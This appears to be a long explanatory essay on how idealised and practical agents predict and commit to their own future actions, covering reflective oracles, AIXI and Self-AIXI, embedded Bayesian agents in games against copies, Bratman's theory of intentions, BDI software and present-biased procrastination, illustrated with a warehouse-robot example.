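Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting doesn't allow payoffs to be arbitrary real numbers. A program can specify only countably many payoffs, and a result that holds with probability one over all real numbers may fail for all of them. The oracle can also make the ties exact, because it assigns the probability left over by programs that never finish, and this affects the players' beliefs. The reply removes the contradiction, but it relies heavily on the oracle. Real robots have nothing that would adjust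 their beliefs until two options were exactly equal, so Foster and Young's result seems the better guide to them. That result still leaves some room for outsiders to make predictions. In some models of learning, the share of heads settles at the equilibrium value even though the players never learn to predict each other.

### One oracle for everyone

There can be more than one consistent forecast, and more than one reflective oracle. Suppose robots A and B each want a charger to themselves. One oracle leads A to charger 1 and B to charger 2, and another does the reverse. Under a third, each robot chooses at random, and they end up at the same charger half the time. All three oracles give correct forecasts, so correctness is no reason to prefer either of the first two to the third.

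If the robots use different oracles, their forecasts can be wrong. If A uses the first oracle and B the second, each goes to charger 1 expecting the other to be at charger 2. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for independent players, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Approximating an oracle doesn't remove the difficulty, because both robots would still have to approximate the same one. Some reflective oracles aren't even limit-computable, because the rules allow arbitrary answers about programs that never finish.

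The assumption is easier to defend for one agent predicting itself, which can use the same oracle to predict both its own actions and its surroundings. Wyeth and colleagues expect their convergence results to hold in this case even if the real world contains no oracle, as long as the world's behaviour falls within the class the agent considers. They apply the construction to Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that is uncertain of its own policy and learns a model of it while acting.

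## How can an agent learn a model of its own policy while acting on it?

An agent can learn its own policy much as it would learn another agent's, by observing its own actions and giving more weight to the hypotheses that predicted them. But it also uses the resulting forecast to choose its next action, which then becomes part of the evidence. The theory of such agents grew out of work on AIXI, an idealised agent that has no model of its own policy.

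AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment that a program could simulate and initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs. As it acts, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule. To choose an action, it works through every possible sequence of future actions and observations, assumes that it will make the best choice at each later point, and takes the first step of the best plan. It multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. No computer could run AIXI. Even with two actions and two possible observations, looking 20 steps ahead means checking about a trillion futures, and AIXI repeats the search after every observation.

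AIXI also assumes that it will carry out its plans. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Because AIXI plans its own actions but doesn't predict them, it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. A robot that had learned to predict its own behavior could avoid those rooms.

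### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replace AIXI's planning with a forecast of this kind. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns about its surroundings as AIXI does, but it also has a list of candidate policies, each with a weight ω. Let π(a | h) be the probability that candidate π gives to action a after history h. The agent's forecast of its own action is the weighted average

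ζ(a | h) = sum of ω(π) × π(a | h).

When the agent takes action a, it updates each weight by Bayes' rule:

new ω(π) = ω(π) × π(a | h) / ζ(a | h).

Suppose the warehouse robot considers two candidates. The careful one has a 0.9 probability of stopping work in time to charge, and the careless one has a 0.3 probability. The robot gives them equal weights, so its forecast of stopping in time is 0.6. The dispatcher then gives it a job it can't refuse, and it stops in time. The new weights are 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75 for the careful candidate and 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.25 for the careless one. The next forecast is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75.

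For each possible action, Self-AIXI calculates the reward it would expect if it took that action now and its later actions followed the forecast ζ. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the earlier example of an extra job before the charging slot, accepting was worth 10 − 30(1 − p) points, where p is the probability that the robot stops in time. With the forecasts above, that is −2 before the update and 2.5 after it. So the robot now accepts, provided that accepting gives it no new information about itself.

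The agent optimises only its next action, but the improvements accumulate. By its own estimates, the action it chooses is at least as good as the one it would have taken by following its forecast. Once that action enters the history, the forecast comes to include the improvement, and the agent's next choice builds on it. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go, learns in a similar way. It trains a network to predict the moves its search recommends, then uses the network to guide later searches.

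Catt and colleagues tested a rough, computable approximation of Self-AIXI against a similar one of AIXI in five small environments. Both agents estimated the value of an action by simulating what might follow. The AIXI version chose its later actions in the simulation at random, while the self-modelling version used a learned forecast of them. After 10,000 steps, the self-modelling version was ahead in three environments, including a maze where its average reward over the last 2,000 steps was 1.08, against −1.0 for the AIXI version. There was no significant difference in simple versions of poker and rock-paper-scissors. The AIXI version can also reach optimal play with more data and computing time, so the self-modelling version's advantage is speed. The results come from a single run per environment.

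### Does it catch up with AIXI?

Catt and colleagues' main claim is that, as Self-AIXI gains experience, the expected gap between its value and AIXI's shrinks to zero. They argue that as the agent's forecast of its own actions becomes accurate, the best available action eventually becomes hardly better than what the agent already expected to do. If no single change of action would help at any point, the whole policy should be close to optimal.

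The forecast is guaranteed to become accurate only if Self-AIXI's own policy is among the candidates, and Catt and colleagues left open which list would include it. Simply adding the missing policy may not work, because a new candidate changes the forecast, which can change the agent's choices and make the added policy out of date. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues supplied a suitable list using the class of reflective-oracle policies from the previous section. They proved that this list includes the policy of a version of Self-AIXI that uses it.

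Wyeth and colleagues also noticed that one of the 2023 formulas uses the wrong weights, because it doesn't update the candidates' weights on the action the agent is evaluating. This can reverse a decision. Suppose the careful candidate accepts 30 percent of extra jobs and the careless one 90 percent, and the robot gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If it accepts the job, the update multiplies the weights by 0.3 and 0.9, which gives 0.225 for both, so the two candidates are equally likely again. The probability of stopping in time returns to 0.6, and the robot should refuse. Under the 2023 formula, the probability of stopping in time stays at 0.75, and the robot accepts. Wyeth and colleagues think the formula was probably a slip, since the rest of the paper treats the agent's latest action as evidence.

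A more serious gap concerns actions the agent avoids. The proof needs a condition that Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the agent's expected behavior must not be much further below optimal after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. They conjectured that this condition holds except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues left the question open and noted that nobody had shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

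Wyeth argues that the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives an example called "sink or swim". An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Its best plan is to jump in and swim, but if it isn't sure it would swim, it may never jump and so never find out. The robot can get stuck in the same way. If the dispatcher had not forced a job on it, its forecast would have stayed at 0.6, it would have refused every extra job, and it would never have seen itself stop in time, even though its forecasts about everything it did could have been perfect.

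AIXI would jump, because it assumes it will follow its plan. That assumption is right on the island but wrong in the radioactive room, and Wyeth suspects that some trade-off between the two is unavoidable. He tried to replace the disputed condition with a more transparent one, that the agent is already nearly certain it will go on choosing by the same rule, but he has since marked the resulting theorem as broken because the agent may still undervalue actions it doesn't take. Some work had already built on the original claim before Wyeth raised these objections. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), for example, treat convergence as proved in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* when they argue that such agents tend to seek control over their surroundings.

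### Occasional random actions

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the need for the condition by changing the agent. At each step, the paper's version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability τ, and otherwise the action with the highest value. With two actions and τ = 0.02, each action has a probability of at least 0.01, so any particular sequence of three actions has a probability of at least one in a million. As the agent's forecast of its whole future becomes accurate, it must therefore become accurate about these sequences too. The robot occasionally accepts an extra job, sees itself stop in time, and learns that it can rely on itself to do so.

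The agent never becomes perfect, because it never stops exploring. If 1 is the highest possible value, the proof implies that the agent eventually falls short of the best policy by at most 2τ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and one random action in a thousand (τ = 0.001), that is 0.02. The result holds with probability 1 in every environment the agent considers, as long as its candidate policies include its own, random actions included. AIXI has no such guarantee. In general, no deterministic policy is guaranteed to stay within a fixed distance of the best if that distance is less than a quarter.

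This guarantee is limited because it compares the agent only with the best policy available from its current situation. If a random action sends the robot over the edge of the loading dock and breaks it, no policy can do well from there, so the broken robot still meets the standard. An agent that explores forever will eventually take any fatal action that remains available to it. Catt and colleagues avoided the strictest standards of optimality partly because earlier work had shown that agents that meet them are certain to die.

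Kim and Lee also describe AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that has no list of environments or policies. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. A robot of this kind might learn from its records that accepting an extra job usually leads to 6 points over the next hour, without representing the warehouse or its own later movements. The prediction still depends on what the robot will do later. AIQI therefore has a very coarse self-model, which predicts how much reward the agent will get but not what it will do.

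The agent also can't know the total reward over the next H steps until those steps have passed, so the latest totals are always missing from its history. Kim and Lee solve this by entering a total only once every N steps and using N predictors in turn, so that one of them is always up to date. When γ is 0.9, the agent comes within 0.1 of the best value if it uses totals over 66 steps, rounds them to a thousand levels, enters one every 104 steps, and takes one random action in a thousand.

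AIQI also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its list of possible predictors must include the correct one, which depends on AIQI's own policy. It is also poor at learning from someone else's behaviour. If a human drives the robot for a month, AIQI may learn how well each action turns out when the human makes the later choices, and this can differ when AIQI makes them. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in such a case even though AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same record.

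### One model for the agent and its world

Self-AIXI learns about itself and its environment separately. It uses its actions to update only the weights on policies, and its observations to update only the weights on environments. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an agent's policy and its environment are often connected, since other agents in the environment may run the same software or have arrived at the same solution to a similar problem.

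An "embedded Bayesian agent" uses a single list of hypotheses, called universes, each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. Each universe gives a probability to the agent's next action a and, once the agent has acted, to its next percept e. After each of these events, the agent multiplies every universe's weight by the probability that universe gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The weighted average ρ of all the universes contains a self-model, ρ(a | h), and a model of the surroundings, ρ(e | h, a), where h is the history of actions and percepts so far. Because the agent's own action shifts the weights, the second model reflects both what an action would cause and what it would reveal about which universe is correct.

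An embedded agent can plan over all its future actions, as AIXI does, and ignore its self-model. It can also compare only the options for its next action and use the self-model to predict its later actions, as Self-AIXI does. A third option is to plan k steps ahead and rely on the self-model after that. Once the self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, planning k steps on top of it amounts to planning 2k steps, and the horizon keeps growing as the self-model learns. Under further assumptions, all these agents eventually plan as if their horizon were unlimited.

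Planning also requires ρ to give every finite history a probability above zero, a condition that Meulemans and colleagues call a "grain of uncertainty". This condition prevents the 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to satisfy it. But an agent's estimate for an action can still be unreasonable when the action's probability is tiny, as it was for the agent that feared cosmic rays. Wyeth considers it an open problem how such agents behave once they are almost certain that they won't take some action.

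The agent's initial weights determine how much it expects others to resemble it. Suppose a robot's control program is 1,000 bits long. Describing two robots that run unrelated programs of this length takes about 2,000 bits, whereas describing two copies takes little more than 1,000. If a hypothesis's weight halves with each extra bit, the hypothesis that both robots run the same program starts with far more weight than any single hypothesis that pairs that program with an unrelated one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that initial weights which favour simple universes in this way always connect the agent's policy with its environment. They also show that if the true universe is drawn according to the agent's initial weights, the joint model's predictions are on average at least as good as those of two separate models. In a particular universe where the agents are unlike each other, the joint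 model may learn more slowly.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice between joint and separate models matters. Wyeth shows that when both kinds of model cover everything a program can do with the same reflective oracle, the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a fixed factor. With enough evidence, an agent using either kind of model can come to predict like an agent using the other. But the factor can be enormous, and an agent that meets a copy of itself only once has no time to learn.

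### Playing against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself and knows this. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs for the agent:

| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| The agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own and thinks that the copy will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is then worth 2q, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is 1 more whatever q is. An embedded agent instead considers what each of its own actions would indicate about the copy. Since the copy will make the same choice, the agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

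Cooperating can be the better choice even if the other player isn't a perfect copy. Let s be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth 2s, and defecting is worth 3(1 − s) + s = 3 − 2s, so the agent should cooperate if s is greater than 0.75. For example, suppose the agent thinks the other player is either an exact copy or someone who tosses a coin, and its own choice is no evidence of which. Then it should cooperate if it thinks a copy is more likely.

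Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium here, because either player would gain by defecting alone. Meulemans and colleagues define a subjective embedded equilibrium as one in which each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs about the universe, including how the others' behaviour correlates with its own. Mutual cooperation between copies is an equilibrium of this kind if both recognise the similarity.

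Their main theorem concerns repeated games in which the agents know the payoffs and see each other's actions. It assumes that each agent plans optimally with a model that has a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. A grain of truth means that the true universe, including the agent and its learning, has positive weight in the agent's model. Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, the agents eventually play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's predictions may still be off by up to ε. A similar result, with a looser kind of equilibrium, holds when the agents see only part of what happens and don't know the game.

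The theorem permits cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose each of two copies starts with a strong belief that the other will defect whatever it does itself. Both defect in every round, as each predicted. Neither sees what would happen if it cooperated, so nothing corrects the belief. This outcome is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues define a stricter "embedded equilibrium", in which each policy must be a best response given how similar the agents really are, but they prove convergence to it only under additional conditions.

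### Evidence about oneself

Embedded agents cooperate with their copies because they reason evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues say these agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. They also describe a causal version, in which the agent updates its weights on what it observes but not on what it does. They prefer the evidential version because it allows new ways to cooperate, and because language models and similar predictors estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist, who would say that the agent can't influence its copy and loses a point by cooperating, whatever the copy does.

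The robot that refuses an extra job because a careless robot would accept it reasons in the same way, and here the reasoning seems to go wrong. Accepting the job wouldn't make it careless. When the time came, it would compare stopping with carrying on, see that it would lose 30 points by missing the slot, and stop. Neither of its two candidate policies describes a robot that chooses like this. If its true policy were among the candidates, it could learn that accepting is no sign of carelessness, but only if it sometimes accepted. The evidence is much better in the game against a copy, because one program produces both choices.

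### From the ideal to a machine

These results depend heavily on the grain of truth, which is harder to secure for an embedded agent than for an ordinary learner. An ordinary learner's environment doesn't depend on its initial beliefs, but an embedded agent's initial weights affect its choices, which are part of the universe it is trying to learn. Changing the weights therefore also changes what the agent has to learn. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles, and also with a new universal predictor that can reason correctly about programs that use it. They prove that such a predictor exists, but like a reflective oracle, it is a mathematical idealisation that no ordinary program can reproduce exactly.

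The guarantees also concern the long run. An embedded agent's total expected prediction error, measured in bits, is at most −log₂ w, where w is its initial weight for the true universe. If the shortest description of that universe is a million bits long and w is 2^−1,000,000, the agent could accumulate up to a million bits of error before its predictions settled. Although that is very little over an unlimited lifetime, it may be far too much for a robot with limited time to learn.

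Matching AIXI isn't always a good result either. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, shows how much AIXI's performance depends on its initial weights. For any version of AIXI, another set of weights that also covers every computable environment gives that version almost the worst possible average score and some other policy almost the best. Under some weights, doing nothing is nearly optimal.

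Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as a theoretical model of systems built on large language models, which also predict actions and observations with a single network. Such a network gets its initial expectations from its training data, which may or may not have given it a good model of its own policy. Developers also currently tend to use the network only as a starting point and train it further on rewards for past behaviour, rather than having it use its predictions about the future to choose actions.

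## How can an agent settle a future action without predicting it in detail?

People settle future actions by making plans. A traveller who intends to fly home on Sunday can arrange for someone to meet her plane even if she hasn't yet decided how to get to the airport. She expects to be on the plane because she has decided to take it, whereas Self-AIXI forecasts its later actions from its past ones. In the best-known theory of such plans, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) describes intentions as elements of partial plans, which the agent fills in as the time for action approaches.

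Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for settling actions ahead of time. Deliberation takes time, so an agent that left every decision to the last moment would often have to act without thinking. Agents also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later activities.

### What a plan leaves open

At two o'clock, the warehouse robot plans to use a particular charger for forty minutes, starting at three. The plan doesn't specify the route, when the robot will set off, or what it will do until then. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) distinguish two kinds of gap. A plan can cover some periods and not others, and it can settle on an end without settling on the means.

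A plan is easier to keep if it leaves some details open. If aisle 6 closes, the robot has to abandon a plan to reach charger 2 through aisle 6, but it can keep a plan that specifies only charger 2. It must still fill in the missing details in time. If the drive takes 6 minutes and the robot has to arrive by 3:00, it needs a route by 2:54.

The intention to charge guides the rest of the robot's planning. It gives the robot a definite problem to work on, which is how to get to the charger. It also serves as an assumption for other plans, so the robot can accept a heavy job at four on the basis that its battery will be full. And it rules out options that conflict with it:

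| New request | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Move a pallet from 2:20 to 2:40 | Compares the job with other uses of the time |
| Move a pallet from 2:50 to 3:10 | Refuses without working out what the job is worth |
| Clear a blocked fire exit at 3:05 | Compares the job with charging, because fire exits are on a list of exceptions |

Refusing the second request saves effort only if checking for conflicts takes much less work than comparing options. Checking whether two time slots overlap is easy enough. Bratman and colleagues also allow for imperfect filters, which let some conflicting options through or block some harmless ones. They call the list of exceptions a filter override.

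### When to think again

Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given the agent's present beliefs. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, he saw no general reason to act on the intention. Bratman objected that this overlooks the drawbacks of reopening a decision, especially when the agent has built other plans on it.

Suppose that at 2:30 the robot learns that charger 1, which is slightly closer, has become free. Switching would save a minute of driving, but comparing the chargers and rearranging its other plans would take two minutes. The robot would switch if it reconsidered, but it does better by not reconsidering. It can't deal with such cases by first deliberating about whether to reconsider, because that takes time too. Bratman thinks that agents have to rely on habits here. If a habit works well enough in the long run, it is reasonable to follow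 it without stopping to think, even on an occasion when reconsidering would have been better.

He restricts this claim to agents that don't stop to deliberate about the matter. Otherwise it might justify "rule-worship", following a rule even when one can see that breaking it would be better. He conjectures that people who design artificial planners may not need the restriction.

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the choice between reconsidering a plan and carrying on with Rosie, an imaginary repair robot that has brought a new tube for a faulty video display. If Rosie finds that someone has just turned the contrast down, reconsidering is clearly worthwhile. If the old tube turns out to be repairable, Rosie may lose more time comparing repair with replacement than the better option saves. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders because of a conflicting option, and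 bold when it carries on. No design can guarantee that an agent reconsiders exactly when doing so is worthwhile. They point out that such a design would also be odd, because an agent that deliberated only when it was going to change its plan for the better might as well skip the deliberation and take the new option.

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how cautious an agent should be. They used Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and an agent earns points by filling them before they vanish. They varied how fast the world changed, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before planning again. The most cautious agents replanned after every step, while the boldest replanned only after finishing a plan. Kinny and Georgeff measured the share of available points each agent earned.

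Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast, provided that planning didn't take too long. Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes a second and planning takes two. A bold agent, which plans once, arrives after 12 seconds, and a cautious one, which replans before every step, arrives after 30. But if the hole vanishes after two steps, the bold agent still walks the other eight. Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents improved if they also replanned whenever their target vanished, which is a simple kind of filter override.

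A similar trade-off appears in agents built on language models, many of which write out a plan as text before acting. In 2025 Davide Paglieri and colleagues found that planning before every action was expensive and made such agents worse at long tasks, but that never planning also held them back. They trained agents to decide for themselves when to plan, and these agents achieved more complex goals in Crafter, a survival game. A written plan works as an intention only if the agent keeps consulting it and is reluctant to rewrite it. (A later section covers plans that researchers have decoded from a network's activations.)

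### Persistent goals

The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned much of Bratman's theory into formal logic. Their central idea is a persistent goal. An agent x has a persistent goal that φ if:

1. x has chosen that φ will be true later;
2. x believes that φ is not true now; and
3. x will not give up this choice before it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

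Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, write this definition out in symbols. In a shorter notation, let B(p) mean "x believes that p" and G(p) mean "x has chosen that p will be true later". The three conditions are then

G(φ) ∧ B(¬φ) ∧ BEFORE(B(φ) ∨ B(never φ), ¬G(φ)).

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". BEFORE(p, q) means that if q ever becomes true, p becomes true first.

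An intention to do something is then a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that one was about to do it. The belief requirement excludes accidents. If a forklift pushes the robot onto charger 2, the robot is where it intended to be, but it hasn't carried out its intention.

Creel and colleagues try to answer three objections that Munindar Singh raised in 1992. One is that an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. Once the robot has driven forward a metre, it believes it has done so, and a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true. Creel and colleagues therefore tie each intended action to an expected result. Driving the second metre takes the robot somewhere new, so it can still be a goal.

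Singh also objected that the definition requires too much foresight. A robot that intends both to deliver a parcel and to charge its battery would have to know in advance how the steps of the two plans will alternate. Creel and colleagues add a weaker kind of intention that doesn't require a complete plan. The agent is committed to having done something that brings about the result. In the stronger kind, the agent also believes that it is about to carry out a particular plan that will succeed. The robot can have the weaker intention at two o'clock and the stronger one when it starts to drive.

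The third objection is that one of Cohen and Levesque's theorems seems to guarantee results without requiring any action. They assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, and they define a persistent goal as one that an agent can drop only if it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. So if the robot never comes to believe that charging is impossible, and is never wrong about whether it has charged, it must eventually charge, even if it does nothing to make that happen. Creel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents don't put off acting forever. A designer can reasonably require this, but the logic doesn't show how to build an agent that meets the requirement.

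### The Little Nell problem

An agent that relies on its own plans can reason itself into abandoning them. In a story that Drew McDermott published in 1982, a villain has tied Little Nell to a railway track, and Dudley Doright has time to save her. Dudley intends to save her and, because he is confident that he does what he intends, believes that she will be saved. When he then reviews his plans, he sees no point in working towards something that will happen anyway, so he drops the intention and the train kills Nell.

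The warehouse robot could make the same mistake. It plans to charge at three, concludes that its battery will be full by four, and therefore cancels the charging slot.

Cohen and Levesque's definition prevents this because the robot may drop the goal only when it believes that the battery is full now or never will be. A belief that it will be full later isn't enough. Thomason (2016) objects in *The Little Nell Problem* that such agents are too stubborn. If the robot learns at 2:10 that a technician will replace its battery at 2:50, it should give up its charging slot at once, but under this rule it keeps the slot until the technician has finished.

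Cohen and Levesque also let an agent hold a goal relative to a condition and drop the goal when it no longer believes the condition. This could handle the technician case if the condition were "the battery won't be full unless I charge it". But the designer then needs an account of "unless", which McDermott had already called the difficult part.

Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley's reason for acting is that Nell might die. Dudley can still believe this after making his plan. Thomason replies that if bare possibilities counted as reasons, agents would have far too many reasons to act. A stock might go up and might go down, so an investor would have reason both to buy it and to sell it.

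Thomason's own rule is that an agent should drop an intention if it believes that the goal would come about even if it acted on no plan to achieve it. Under this rule, the robot shouldn't cancel its slot at charger 2 just because it would otherwise go to charger 1 and still have a full battery by four. Going to charger 1 would also be acting on a plan to charge.

To apply this rule, the agent must work out what would happen if it did something it doesn't expect to do, and the agent in the five-and-ten problem went wrong on this kind of question. Thomason suggests two practical approximations. The robot can check what would happen if it followed its other plans for the afternoon, such as moving pallets until five. Or it can store its reasons for each belief about the future. If "my battery will be full by four" depends on "I will be at charger 2 at three", the robot keeps its intention. If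 the belief depends only on the technician's visit, the robot drops the intention. The second method seems safer, because the robot only has to look up what its forecast depends on.

Thomason's rule doesn't settle every case. Suppose two robots each promise to clear the fire exit if the other doesn't. If each relies on the other's promise, neither clears it. If each works out that the other will reason this way, both try to clear it. If each takes the reasoning one step further and expects the other to try, neither does.

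### A loop for acting on intentions

Belief-desire-intention systems, or BDI systems, put these ideas into working software. Beliefs represent the state of the world, desires represent what the system could try to achieve, and intentions represent what it has settled on. In Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, the program starts with some beliefs, desires and intentions and then repeats these steps:

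1. Read the queue of new events and list the options they give rise to.
2. Deliberate, and select some of the options.
3. Add the selected options to the intentions.
4. If an intention calls for a basic action now, perform it.
5. Add any new outside events to the queue.
6. Drop desires and intentions that have succeeded.
7. Drop desires and intentions that have become impossible.

When the robot's battery runs low, the first step might list both chargers as options, the second might select charger 2, and the third would store that choice as an intention. On each later pass, the robot drives a little further. The sixth step removes the intention once the robot has charged, and the seventh removes it if charger 2 breaks down.

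A program that derived every consequence of its beliefs on each pass could take unlimited time to act. Rao and Georgeff therefore restrict beliefs to simple facts about the present, and programmers write a library of plans in advance. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition for using it, and a body of actions and smaller goals. An intention is a stack of these plans. A robot's stack might have "recharge" at the bottom, "get to charger 2" above it and "drive down aisle 6" on top. The robot chooses its route only when it needs one, and if a pallet blocks the aisle, it can replace the top entry and keep the other two.

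The designer also decides how firmly the system keeps its intentions. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its existing commitments. A single-minded agent gives up an intention when its beliefs change in relevant ways, and an open-minded one also does so when its desires change. Rao and Georgeff's example is OASIS, an air-traffic system undergoing trials at Sydney airport in 1995. Its agent for scheduling landings was single-minded. It kept to its landing order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. A change in the wind alone did not make it recalculate the order, although classical decision theory would have required it to.

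### Intentions in a database

In *BDI Agents*, the same program chooses intentions and maintains them. Yoav Shoham separated these jobs in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). A planner decides what to do and enters its decisions in a database of future actions, each with a time, such as "start charging at charger 2, 3:00". A second database holds beliefs. The system must keep the two databases consistent as the planner makes new decisions and the robot learns new facts.

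Shoham treats an action's preconditions differently from its effects. The robot can schedule a charge at charger 2 for three o'clock without believing that the charger will be free, as long as it doesn't believe that the charger will be occupied. Once it has scheduled the charge, it assumes that charging will succeed and can plan on having a full battery. The robot can therefore commit to charging before it knows how everything will turn out.

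In 2010 Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham gave this view a formal model, which separates beliefs that depend on the agent's intentions from those that don't. This also helps with the Little Nell problem, because the belief "my battery will be full by four" then clearly depends on the plan to charge, and the agent drops the belief if the planner cancels the slot.

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, require that the agent be able to perform its intended actions with all their preconditions met. It isn't enough to check each action separately. Suppose the robot has 30 percent of its charge left and intends to do two jobs before three o'clock, each of which uses 20 percent. It can do either job but not both, so its intentions are incoherent even though neither is impossible. Their logic also covers what happens when the agent adopts a new intention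 or learns a new fact.

A theorem from the same line of research describes every way of revising beliefs and intentions that meets certain requirements. Each amounts to a ranking of the possible courses of events, which determines the new beliefs, and a rule for choosing which intentions to keep. The theorem leaves the choice of rule open, so the planner or its designer has to decide which of the two jobs the robot should give up.

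### Is an intention just a prediction?

One could object that the robot's reservation is just a forecast that it will be at charger 2, and that calling it an intention adds nothing. Some philosophers hold that intentions are beliefs that agents reach by reasoning about what to do. Velleman's self-fulfilling beliefs, discussed earlier, make this view more plausible. Thomason makes the weaker claim that intending something involves believing that one will act on it.

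Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, sets out the natural case for distinguishing intention from belief. Someone might intend to stop at the bookshop on her way home without believing she will, perhaps because she knows how forgetful she is. She might also believe she will go straight past, even though she doesn't intend to. Cohen and Levesque allow for the forgetful person's intention, since they require only that an agent who intends to do something doesn't believe she will fail.

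Side effects show how intending something differs from predicting it. Suppose that when a robot charges at charger 2, it always blocks the aisle beside it. At two o'clock, the robot can be equally sure that it will be charging at 3:05 and that the aisle will be blocked. If it finds at 3:05 that the aisle is clear, it only corrects its forecast. If it finds that it isn't charging, it tries again to connect, because it intended to charge but not to block the aisle.

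An intention may be a kind of belief, one that the agent acts to make true, but the designer must still mark which beliefs are intentions. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Rao and Georgeff develop a logic in which intentions have the same status as beliefs and desires and can't be reduced to them. This shows that intentions can be treated as separate without contradiction, though a philosopher might still classify them differently. Their practical argument from 1995 is stronger. In a changing world, a system doesn't have time to choose again at every step, and it can't safely follow its first choice to the end whatever happens. So it has to store its current choice, whatever the designer calls it.

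The logics in this section treat an intention as something an agent either has or lacks. This is a drawback if the robot often fails to do what it intends. If it has kept only six of its last ten reservations, it can still intend to charge at three and should still look for a route, but it would be unwise to promise the dispatcher a full battery by four.

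## How should an agent use a forecast of its own future conduct?

A single coarse fact about an agent's later conduct can change what it should do now. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), give the example of a woman who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays. She will miss the film shown that day, and the films get better each week, with values to her of 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so she only has to compare the values of the films.

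She is also biased towards the present. On any given Saturday, she counts that day's cost in full and halves all later ones.

| Saturday | Cost of writing today | Cost of writing next week, halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | – |

Suppose she expects that she will later do whatever looks best to her now. On Saturday 1 she puts the report off, intending to write it on Saturday 2. On Saturday 2, waiting another week looks better again, and the same happens on Saturday 3. She writes it on Saturday 4 and misses the best film, a loss of 13.

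Now suppose she has the same bias but knows about it. She can work backwards from the end. On Saturday 3 she would put the report off, because 6.5 is less than 8. So if she doesn't write it on Saturday 2, she will write it on Saturday 4, which looks like a loss of 6.5 from Saturday 2. Writing it on Saturday 2 means giving up only 5, so she will write it then. On Saturday 1 she can therefore go to the cinema, knowing that she will write the report a week later. She gives up 5 instead of 13, and the only extra fact she needed on Saturday 2 was that she would delay on Saturday 3. Without the bias, she would have written the report on Saturday 1 and given up 3.

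An agent can care less about the future and still avoid this trouble. If she halved a cost for each week of delay, much as AIXI discounts rewards by γᵏ, the four costs would be 3, 2.5, 2 and about 1.6 when viewed from Saturday 1. She would plan to write on the last Saturday, and she would still agree with that plan on every earlier Saturday.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists call an agent naive if it plans as if its later preferences will match its present ones. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will prefer later and picks the best plan among those it will carry out. Both ideas go back to Robert Strotz's 1956 paper *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, and Peter Hammond extended them in 1976 to changing tastes in general. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Economics*, Bushong (2025) points out that sophisticated agents always keep their plans,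 because they never make one they would break.

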